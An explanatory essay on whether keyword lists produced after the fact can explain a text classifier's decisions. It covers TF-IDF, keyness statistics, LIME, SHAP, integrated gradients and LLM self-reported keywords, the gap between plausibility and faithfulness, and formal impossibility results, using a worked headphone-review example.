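# Can keywords extracted after the fact explain a text classifier's decisions?

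## What keywords are extracted, and what it would take for them to explain a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, shops use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and researchers use them to sort news articles by subject. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by hand, and most return a label without a reason. Someone who asks for the reason often gets a short list of words from the document, such as "broken" and "refund" for a review labelled negative.

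Keyword lists of this kind are a form of post-hoc explanation, a term *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses for methods that explain a model after it has been trained. The keywords are words or short phrases taken verbatim from the text. Some methods examine the classifier closely to find them, while others produce a readable list without running it.

### From text to label

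The simplest classifiers count words. They compute a score for each class,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where x₁ is the number of times the first word of the vocabulary occurs in the document, w₁ is the weight that training gave to that word, and b is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Word order plays no part, hence the name "bag of words". In such a model a word's weight times its count is its exact contribution to the score, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug a linear model.

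Neural networks have no single weight for a word such as "battery". *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to recognise the topic of newsgroup posts. The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. A set of filters then passes over the text a few words at a time. Each filter keeps only its highest response in the document, and a last layer turns these highest responses into one score per class.

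Since about 2018, developers have more often started from a transformer, a neural network that has already learned to predict words from a very large body of text, and fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples. A transformer recalculates each word's embedding based on the words around it, so "died" gets different numbers after "battery" and after "grandmother". More recently, many users have skipped fine-tuning and instead instructed a large language model to do the classification, for example to label a review as positive or negative. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used this approach with four freely available models. All four were nearly perfect on short English film reviews and much less reliable at finding signs of forced labour in news articles.

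A classifier usually computes a number for each class before it assigns a label, and most methods for explaining its decisions use these numbers. Users of a commercial language model may not have access to them. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the model wrote next to its label.

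### Keywords from the text and from the labels

An invented product review shows how far keyword lists for the same document can diverge:

> The headphones sound great, but the battery died after two days. I returned them.

Suppose a shop's classifier has labelled this review negative and we can see its entire rule, which almost never happens in practice. The classifier gives a review a score of 0.9 for "negative" if it contains "but" or "returned", and 0.1 otherwise. It labels a review negative if the score is above 0.5. The shop has 1,000 reviews, and the classifier labels 400 of them negative.

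Text-only keywords come from the document and perhaps a collection of other documents, with no classifier involved. The usual starting point is TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (2019) gives the formula as Tf × log₂(N / (1 + n)), where Tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number of documents that contain the word. If 15 of the shop's 1,000 reviews mention "headphones", the word scores about 6. "Battery", in 31 reviews, scores about 5, and "sound", in 62, scores about 4. "The" occurs twice in this review but appears in 999 reviews overall, so it scores 0. All the other words score lower than "sound", so the keywords are "headphones", "battery" and "sound".

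Other text-only methods refine the idea. According to *From Statistical Methods to Deep Learning, Automatic Keyphrase Prediction* (2023), YAKE combines five features of each phrase: capitalisation, position, frequency, spread over different sentences and the number of surrounding words. TextRank, as *An Improved Method for Class-specific Keyword Extraction* (2024) describes it, links candidate words that occur near each other and ranks them by their place in the resulting network. Other methods rank candidates by their embeddings. None of these methods uses the classifier, so they would extract the same keywords if it reversed its verdict on the headphones.

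Label-based keywords depend on the classifier, but only through the labels it predicts. The analyst groups the documents by predicted label and looks for words that are more frequent in one group than in the other, using what corpus linguists call a keyness statistic. In the invented shop, "returned" and "but" occur only in reviews labeled "negative" because of the classifier's rule. But "died" also stands out, occurring in 100 of the 400 negative reviews and 24 of the 600 positive ones, since customers whose purchase died tend to add that they returned it. "Refund" stands out for the same reason, although it does not appear in the review about the headphones. The list "but, returned, died, refund" correctly describes the negative class, but only "but" and "returned" influence the classifier, and the analyst cannot tell that from the counts alone.

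### How LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score words

Attribution keywords come from examining the classifier itself. A method scores every word in the document by its effect on the output, and the highest-scoring words become the list. Martens and Provost produced early explanations of this kind for individual documents, covering news topics and helping advertisers who wanted to keep their ads away from certain content. Three later methods now produce many of the lists that people see. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) reports that users outside language research tend to choose LIME and SHAP, probably because the software is easy to apply.

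LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the classifier as a closed box and watches how it responds to damaged copies of the document. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the document and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original, so that lightly damaged copies count for more.
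4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded scores from the presence or absence of each word, using at most K words. The coefficients are the explanation.

ELI5, a software library with a method of this type, makes 5,000 copies by default, and the samples in its documentation contain little except scattered words and punctuation. In the headphones example, the shop's classifier gives 0.9 to a copy such as "headphones great but battery days" and 0.1 to "the headphones sound great battery died". If all copies counted equally, the fitted formula would give "but" and "returned" 0.4 each and every other word zero. Weighting by closeness lowers both figures somewhat, because when one of these words is missing from a lightly damaged copy, the other is usually still there and keeps the score at 0.9.

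SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team among players whose contributions overlap. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words (or other inputs) as the players and the classifier's score as the winnings. Imagine adding the words of the review one at a time, in some order, and crediting each word with the change in score at the moment it arrives. In half of all orders "but" arrives before "returned" and collects the full 0.8; in the other half it arrives second and collects nothing. Averaged over all orders, each of the two words receives 0.4. Formally, the score of word i is

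φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of the other words, f(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the output and a base value, the score to expect with no words known. Taking an empty review as that base, 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives the classifier's 0.9.

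Even the 14 words of this review form 16,384 subsets, so software approximates these values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields them if one replaces its closeness weights with a particular formula, which gives most weight to copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty. They call this Kernel SHAP. The software also needs a way to handle "unknown" words, since a classifier cannot run on a document with gaps. The definition averages over what the missing words might have been, but with text people often just delete them.

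Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks inside the model. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in one of the inputs. The trouble with using it directly is that the output may have levelled off: with both cues present, slightly less of "but" makes no difference to the shop's classifier, and the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a blank baseline, which for text is an embedding of all zeros, move in a straight line towards the real document, and add up the gradients on the way:

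score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the document, x′ the baseline, F the classifier's output and α the fraction of the path covered from x′ to x. Between 20 and 300 steps usually approximate the integral well. Adding up the results over the numbers in a word's embedding gives one score for that word. A smooth version of the shop's rule is F = 0.1 + 0.8(b + r − br), where b and r rise from 0 to 1 as "but" and "returned" are faded in. The gradient for "but" is 0.8(1 − r), which is 0 at the document but averages 0.4 along the path. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the document and the output at the baseline.

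The methods agree here partly because the example is convenient. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case where they disagree, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it limits the result, while averaging over orders divides the credit equally. The paper describes the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. Establishing what any such score can guarantee requires mathematical proof.

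### Keywords that the model reports

A language model can also be prompted to give keywords as reasons for its own decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) instructs a model to list the most important words for the sentiment of a paragraph, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a label and the three most significant words together. For a one-sentence review praising a film that draws the viewer into "the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT answered positive and listed "rhythms, experience, watch".

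The model produces such a list along with the label, whereas LIME took Huang and colleagues about 20 minutes per sentence. But the model writes its keywords the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next, and no step measures the effect of a word. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give every word an importance score before giving the label, it mostly wrote round figures such as 0.5 and 0.75, with fewer than three different values in an average sentence of 18 words. Asking for an explanation also lowered accuracy on 100 film-review sentences, from 92% when ChatGPT gave only the label to between 80% and 88% when it had to explain as well. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each instruction as a different model, so self-reported keywords may come from a slightly different classifier from the one a user runs without them.

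Suppose the shop's classifier is a language model whose labels happen to follow the same crude rule. If asked for its reasons, it could easily output "died, battery, returned", the words a sensible person would give.

| Source of keywords | What the procedure consults | Possible list for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The document and a collection of other texts | headphones, battery, sound |
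| Label-based | Many documents and the labels that the classifier gave them | but, returned, died, refund |
| Attribution | The classifier's responses to altered inputs, or its gradients | but, returned |
| Self-reported | The language model's own statement | died, battery, returned |

Real keyword lists differ in similar ways. On the forced-labour articles, Brandl and Eberle compared the words that people marked as evidence, the words that the language models reported, and the words that two gradient-based attribution methods ranked highest. People favoured narrative words, such as "victims", "poverty" and "children". The models reported drier words, such as "trafficking", "bail" and "Johannesburg". The attribution methods often picked out "Reuters", "CNN" and "By", and gave high scores to the hidden marker for the start of a text. No reader would call that marker a reason, but the models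 need it to process the text, so its high score is not necessarily a mistake.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Which of these lists is the better explanation depends on whether "better" means more plausible or more faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two meanings, which earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The self-reported list for the headphones is plausible but largely unfaithful, since two of its three words don't affect the decision. The attribution list is faithful but looks partly absurd.

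Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

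Plausibility is still worth measuring as a test of the classifier, rather than of the keyword list. Lam et al. (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, consider a prediction trustworthy if the classifier relied mainly on words related in meaning to the class. That is a reasonable requirement, but checking it requires a list that is already faithful, because an unfaithful list could look plausible even if the classifier used a bad rule. An implausible list can be the most useful kind, because it can reveal a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Ribeiro and colleagues found one in a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME returned "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared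 in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept a diagnosis whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot immediately.

Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has an answer key. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to report better keywords and, for want of truly faithful ones, uses the top word from an attribution method as the target. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) checks a language model's explanations against evidence words from a separate linear classifier, whose reasons are visible but are not the language model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that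 existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The invented classifier breaks the last of these, since "but" matters only when "returned" is absent. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for large language models, because the same input can produce different answers on different runs, a missing comma can change a label, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They proposed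 that researchers instead try to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Three claims behind a keyword list

Someone who presents keywords may be claiming that the words describe what the text is about, that they indicate the class, or that the model relied on them for this decision. The same list can accompany any of these claims, and people easily confuse the three.

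Any reader can confirm that the review is about headphones and a battery without knowing that a classifier exists. The claim that "died" marks the negative class is about many documents, and counting can settle it. The count establishes an association but doesn't show what the classifier did with the word. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020) derives keywords for each predicted label, acknowledges that it has not yet verified that they matter to the predictions, and then checks whether a simple classifier built from them gives the same labels. Evidence from inside a model can fall short in a similar way. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn that a model can encode information without using it. For example, a translation system may encode the grammar of a sentence but never use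 it when translating.

To say that a classifier relied on certain words is to make a causal claim. It means that the output would have been different, or at least less certain, if those words had been different and the rest of the text had stayed the same. Supporting that claim requires changing the input or the model and observing the result, or knowing the classifier's rule in advance. Even then, testing one word at a time can mislead. Deleting either "but" or "returned" from the headphones review doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it to 0.1.

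An explanation can also be local, covering one document, or class-wide, covering everything that gets a certain label. Calderon and Reichart observe that a physician treating a patient needs the local kind, while a scientist studying a general pattern needs the wider one. Local keyword lists cannot easily replace a class-wide explanation because, as *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers* (2023) notes, each document contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary that a classifier uses, and nobody can read the explanations of every document. Arras and colleagues addressed this by combining word scores from many documents into a list of representative words for each topic. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that features which matter globally may not matter in a particular case. For example, "returned" belongs on the list for the shop's negative class,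 but a customer who wrote "nice colour, but too small" got the same label without using that word.

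## What can be proved about keyword explanations

A keyword list can depend only on the information used to produce it. For text-only and label-based keywords, this is enough to determine what the list can reveal about a classifier, without any experiment. Attribution methods use the classifier itself, so their limits are harder to establish, and the positive results cover only classifiers much simpler than today's transformers.

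### Two classifiers, one list

A keyword list extracted from the text alone is a function K(d) of the document d and does not depend on the classifier. If one classifier labels d negative and another labels it positive, the list is K(d) in both cases, so it cannot explain why either classifier chose its label. This holds for any keyword method, however sophisticated, that never runs the classifier. The list may well contain words that the classifier used, but it does not show which ones they are.

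*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formally defines when an explanation tells a user more about a classifier than its prediction does. Out of all the classifiers the user considers possible, the prediction rules out those that would have produced a different output. An explanation should rule out more, and the paper calls it trivial if it doesn't. An explanation that ignores the classifier, such as one that reports the largest number in the input, is always trivial. An explanation that repeats the prediction is also trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful.

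Label-based keywords depend on the classifier only through the labels f(d₁), …, f(dₙ) of the documents in the collection. Any two classifiers that agree on these documents get the same list, however differently they work. Suppose the shop replaces its rule with a program that stores the 400 negative reviews and returns "negative" only for an exact copy of one of them. The 1,000 reviews keep their labels, so the word counts don't change, and "but" and "returned" still stand out. Yet if "headphones" is deleted from the headphones review, the new program returns "positive", while the old rule still returns "negative". A frequency comparison could show how a classifier works only if identical predictions implied identical reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests of faithfulness.

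In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the predictions of one that does not. Matching predictions therefore cannot show whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name also suits label-based keywords.

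Keywords that show what a document is about may be all that someone sorting a mailbox needs. Label-based keywords show which words are associated with each label, and they can also be used to refute a simple account of the classifier's rule. For example, "died" occurs in 24 reviews that the shop's classifier labelled positive, so the word alone cannot be enough for a negative label.

LIME and SHAP also use only the classifier's outputs, but they run it on altered copies of the document. A few copies would be enough to distinguish the shop's rule from the program with the stored reviews. Two classifiers that agree on every possible text still get the same scores, but this doesn't matter when the question is whether the label depended on a particular word, because both classifiers respond the same way when that word is removed.

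### How a word that matters can score zero

Even with full access to the classifier, one number per word may be too few. Take a sentiment classifier that gives a score of 0 to an empty text, 0 to "not", +1 to "good" and −1 to "not good". SHAP credits each word with the change it causes when it arrives, averaged over both orders. If "not" arrives first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score from 0 to −1. If "good" arrives first, it raises the score to +1, and "not" then lowers it to −1. The Shapley values are therefore

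φ(not) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) = −1

φ(good) = ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+1) = 0

| Word | Score on its own | Change when added to the other word | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| good | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The values add up to −1, as they should. But "good" gets zero, the average of two opposite effects, even though deleting it changes the score from −1 to 0. A list of the highest-scoring words would therefore contain only "not".

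The word "not" has also been used to argue for Shapley values. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out that "not" has no sentiment in isolation, so a method that scores each word separately would give it about zero and miss its effect on other words. Shapley values do correct this error for "not", but in this example they introduce a similar one for "good".

The axioms behind Shapley values guarantee that a word with no influence scores zero, but not that a word scoring zero has no influence. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature crucial to a prediction scores zero, while a feature with no bearing on that prediction can get the largest score. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Shapley values agree with intuition when a model adds up the contributions of its inputs, but are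 "conceptually limited" when it does not.

One remedy is to score combinations of words. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that negation should show up as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies. In the example, +1 for "good" and −2 for the pair "not" and "good" account for all four scores. Shapley values lose this interaction because they divide the −2 equally between the two words. Longer texts have many more combinations to score, and a 14-word review already has 91 pairs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also notes that once combinations receive scores, the usual axioms no longer determine a unique answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) still favours scoring groups of features, based on a proof that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

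### What LIME recovers from simple classifiers

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, asked whether LIME finds the right words when the classifier is simple enough that the right words are known. They analysed the default software, except for the step that shortens the list of words. To make each altered copy of a text, the software picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks that many at random and removes every occurrence of them.

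Because the copies are random, the coefficients vary from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. This guarantee is weak in practice because the number of copies in the theorem grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For a review with 30 distinct words, that factor alone is about 20 trillion, while the default is 5,000 copies. But in their experiments, 5,000 copies were enough to bring the coefficients close to the predicted values.

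The fixed values have a convenient property. If the classifier's output is a sum of several parts, LIME's coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for those parts, so one can take a rule to pieces and work out each piece separately. For a rule that returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If a rule requires p words at once, it follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas that each of them scores higher than the remaining words by about

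6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

provided that the text is long and all copies count equally. This gives 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three.

This explains why LIME gives each of the shop's two cues 0.4. In the rule 0.1 + 0.8(b + r − br), "but" and "returned" each get 0.8 from their own term and lose 0.4, half of the 0.8 subtracted for the pair. Mardaoui and Garreau tried a similar rule on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Their rule gave 1 if the review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words high coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero.

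For "not good", the same arithmetic gives "good" a coefficient of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so LIME gives the word no weight, just as SHAP does. The analysis covers this case because a classifier that checks for "good" and then for "not" is a very small decision tree. LIME handles each part of the tree's rule correctly, but their contributions to the coefficient cancel.

For a linear classifier that works with TF-IDF values, a word's coefficient is approximately

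1.36 × (weight of the word) × (TF-IDF value of the word in the document)

Apart from the constant, this is the word's actual contribution to the score. The derivation assumes that all copies count equally and that no single word dominates the document. Still, the formula agreed well with an experiment that used default settings on a document of 29 distinct words.

In practice, copies with more words removed get less weight. A parameter called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one experiment, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25. So a user could read "came" as evidence for or against the label, depending on a setting that is not part of the classifier.

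Mardaoui and Garreau left non-linear models for later. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) extended the analysis to a small neural network with one layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each word. Many researchers have used these attention weights as explanations. Lopardo and colleagues derived exact formulas for the gradient and an approximation of LIME's coefficients, and concluded that both offer more insight than the attention weights. In their sentiment prediction example, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only the attention weights ranked "popular" above it. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label. The formulas do not cover practical transformers, which stack many such layers.

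### The impossibility theorems

For richer classifiers, the main results are negative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees the scores for one prediction and wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed. It might rise, fall or stay the same. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

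- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. For any such method, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can choose any behaviour near the example and any number, and find a model that behaves in this way and gives the input that number as its score. A model whose output rises with the input and a model whose output falls can therefore have the same score. It follows that every test based on the scores alone satisfies

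specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin does equally well.

The proof relies on the requirement that the scores account for the whole difference between the baseline and the example. This makes them depend on what the model does far from the example. One can therefore leave the model unchanged near the example and alter it elsewhere until the score takes the desired value.

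The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain the bent versions, which neural networks of reasonable size are. It also requires an input that can vary continuously around its current value, and a baseline that extends beyond that range. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the proof would work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The numbers in an embedding vary continuously, but a word has only two values, present or absent, so the theorem does not apply directly to deleting words.

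Shapley scores for words have a similar limit. The Shapley formula gives the effect of deleting a word from the complete document a weight of 1/M, where M is the number of words. For the headphones review, that weight is 1/14, and the other 13/14 comes from fragments such as "great battery days", which no customer would write. Unless we know something about how the classifier handles fragments, we can infer little from a word's score about its effect in the actual review, even when the text is as short as "not good".

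Günther and colleagues proved a related result for data in tables. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. For decision trees of unlimited depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative in this sense. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth. They leave text to future work.

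In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg objected to the habit of refuting explanation methods by counterexample. No explanation is perfectly faithful, so counterexamples always exist, and finding another one teaches little. This criticism is fair for isolated examples but applies less to Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem holds at every example and concerns exactly the behaviour the user is asking about. However, the theorem is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The tests did not include text classifiers.

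Several options remain despite the theorems. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the user can run the model repeatedly on the changes of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Checking words can take far fewer runs. One run shows whether the label stays the same without "returned", and another shows whether it stays the same without both "returned" and "but". Trying every combination of words would still take a large number of runs, even for this short review.

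### Rudin's alternative and the replies

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes after the fact and build models that people can understand directly. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know in which cases it is wrong.

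This argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A keyword list can make a smaller claim that is incomplete but still true. For example, "Without 'but' and 'returned', the classifier would not have labelled this review negative" is true of the shop's classifier, although nobody could use that sentence to classify other reviews. Rudin's second point is harder to answer, because nothing in a keyword list indicates whether it is accurate.

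The case for interpretable models also depends on how well they perform. Rudin's best example is a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS with its more than 130 factors. But Rudin claims comparable accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, and text is different because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. The nearest equivalent for text is a linear bag-of-words classifier, whose keywords explain its decisions exactly. It has to be tested on each task to see whether it is accurate enough. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, which would encourage such tests. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an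 interpretable model performs equally well.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be verified. Researchers described attention that way until experiments cast doubt on the description.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give a different reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They grant that explanations are approximate but argue that doctors can still benefit from one that does not reproduce the model's reasoning, much as they benefit from colleagues whose stated reasons do not match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw highlighted regions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the system's output. They also cite Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped users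 predict how a model would respond to changed inputs.

Of these findings, only Wang and Yin's concerns whether users understood the model. Better diagnoses show that the highlights were useful, but useful highlights need not be faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random words and punctuation shows. The reply therefore holds only for some purposes. Günther and colleagues, despite their negative theorems, consider post-hoc explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. A developer who finds "returned" in a LIME list can test it, and loses only a little time if the list was wrong. Someone who wants to contest an automated decision usually cannot run such a test, so they need an explanation that is already reliable.

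### From the classifier to the world

Some researchers want to use explanations to learn about the subject a model was trained on. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post-hoc methods can provide justified scientific understanding even though they approximate the model imperfectly. Oh and Jin (2026) set a stricter limit in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, arguing that even a highly faithful explanation of a highly reliable model does not justify a claim about how the world works. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, but neither measures whether the model's inner workings match the causes of those outcomes.

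Oh and Jin support this with three cases. The first is a study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. The explanations correctly showed this reliance, and swapping the markers between images confirmed it. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. In the second case, a misleading cue predicts the disease in every population that researchers can test, as the patient's position on the table might. A model that uses the position and a model that uses signs of the disease then make identical predictions, so more testing of this kind cannot tell them apart. In the third case, a model gives the correct answer for every possible input but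 computes it differently from the way nature produces it.

This is the invariance argument applied to evidence about the world. Any two models with the same predictions get the same accuracy scores, just as they get the same label-based keywords. Part of Oh and Jin's reasoning seems too strict, however. They hold that reliability and faithfulness cannot justify a belief about structure, because both could be equally good if the belief were false. That standard would rule out nearly every conclusion drawn from samples, since the evidence is nearly always compatible with some other explanation. If a model stays accurate at new hospitals, that at least rules out the cues that fail there, which makes the remaining candidates more probable. Oh and Jin are still right that faithful explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, and that supporting those hypotheses takes established theory,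 comparable cases or an intervention.

They assume that the keywords are faithful to the classifier, so their argument doesn't challenge claims about the classifier itself. It does matter to a shop that wants to know why its customers are unhappy. "Returned" may be a perfectly faithful keyword for the negative class, but the customer returned the headphones as a result of being disappointed, and the cause of the disappointment was the battery, which the classifier did not use.

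## Comparing word frequencies across a classifier's predicted classes

Label-based keywords rely on keyness statistics from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. Linguists use these statistics to compare, for example, British with American English. They call the texts of interest the target corpus and the texts they compare them with the reference corpus. With a classifier, the target corpus is usually all the texts that received a certain label, and the reference corpus is the rest.

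### Calculating keyness

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 sentences positive and 1,000 negative. The word "excellent" occurs in 60 of the positive sentences and 20 of the negative ones.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "excellent" | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Sentences without it | 940 | 980 | 1,920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If the word had nothing to do with the label, we would expect its 80 sentences to split evenly, 40 on each side, and the other 1,920 to split into 960 and 960. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences between the observed counts O and these expected counts E:

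χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 20²/40 + 20²/40 + 20²/960 + 20²/960 ≈ 20.8

Software may give a slightly different figure. The *textstat_keyness* function in quanteda, an R package, applies a small correction by default that lowers the result to 19.8. It also adds a minus sign if the word is rarer in the target than expected. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, prefer log-likelihood, a related statistic that is more accurate when words are rare or the two groups differ greatly in size. Here it gives 20.9. Most tools count every occurrence of a word instead of the sentences that contain it, but the arithmetic is the same.

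The chi-squared value measures how strong the evidence is that the word and the label go together. If they were unrelated, a value of 20.8 or more would occur by chance about five times in a million. When the word's rates stay the same, chi-squared grows in proportion to the amount of text, so even a small difference can produce a high value. For example, a word might occur in 21 of every 1,000 positive sentences and 20 of every 1,000 negative ones. With 1,000 sentences on each side, its value is 0.02. With 800,000 on each side, its value is 19.9, nearly as high as that of "excellent" in the small sample, although no reader would notice the difference in frequency.

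Large collections can make almost every word statistically significant. Rayson and Potts discuss a study by Seale and colleagues that compared over two million words of interviews and online posts by women with breast cancer and men with prostate cancer. Every keyword had a p-value below 0.00000001, so the p-values could not be used to tell strong keywords from weak ones. The usual tests also treat each word as a separate random draw, although authors repeat themselves and keep returning to the same subject within a text. Mildenberger (2023) argues in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that this assumption leads to false positives, and that a test should treat whole documents as the units of the sample.

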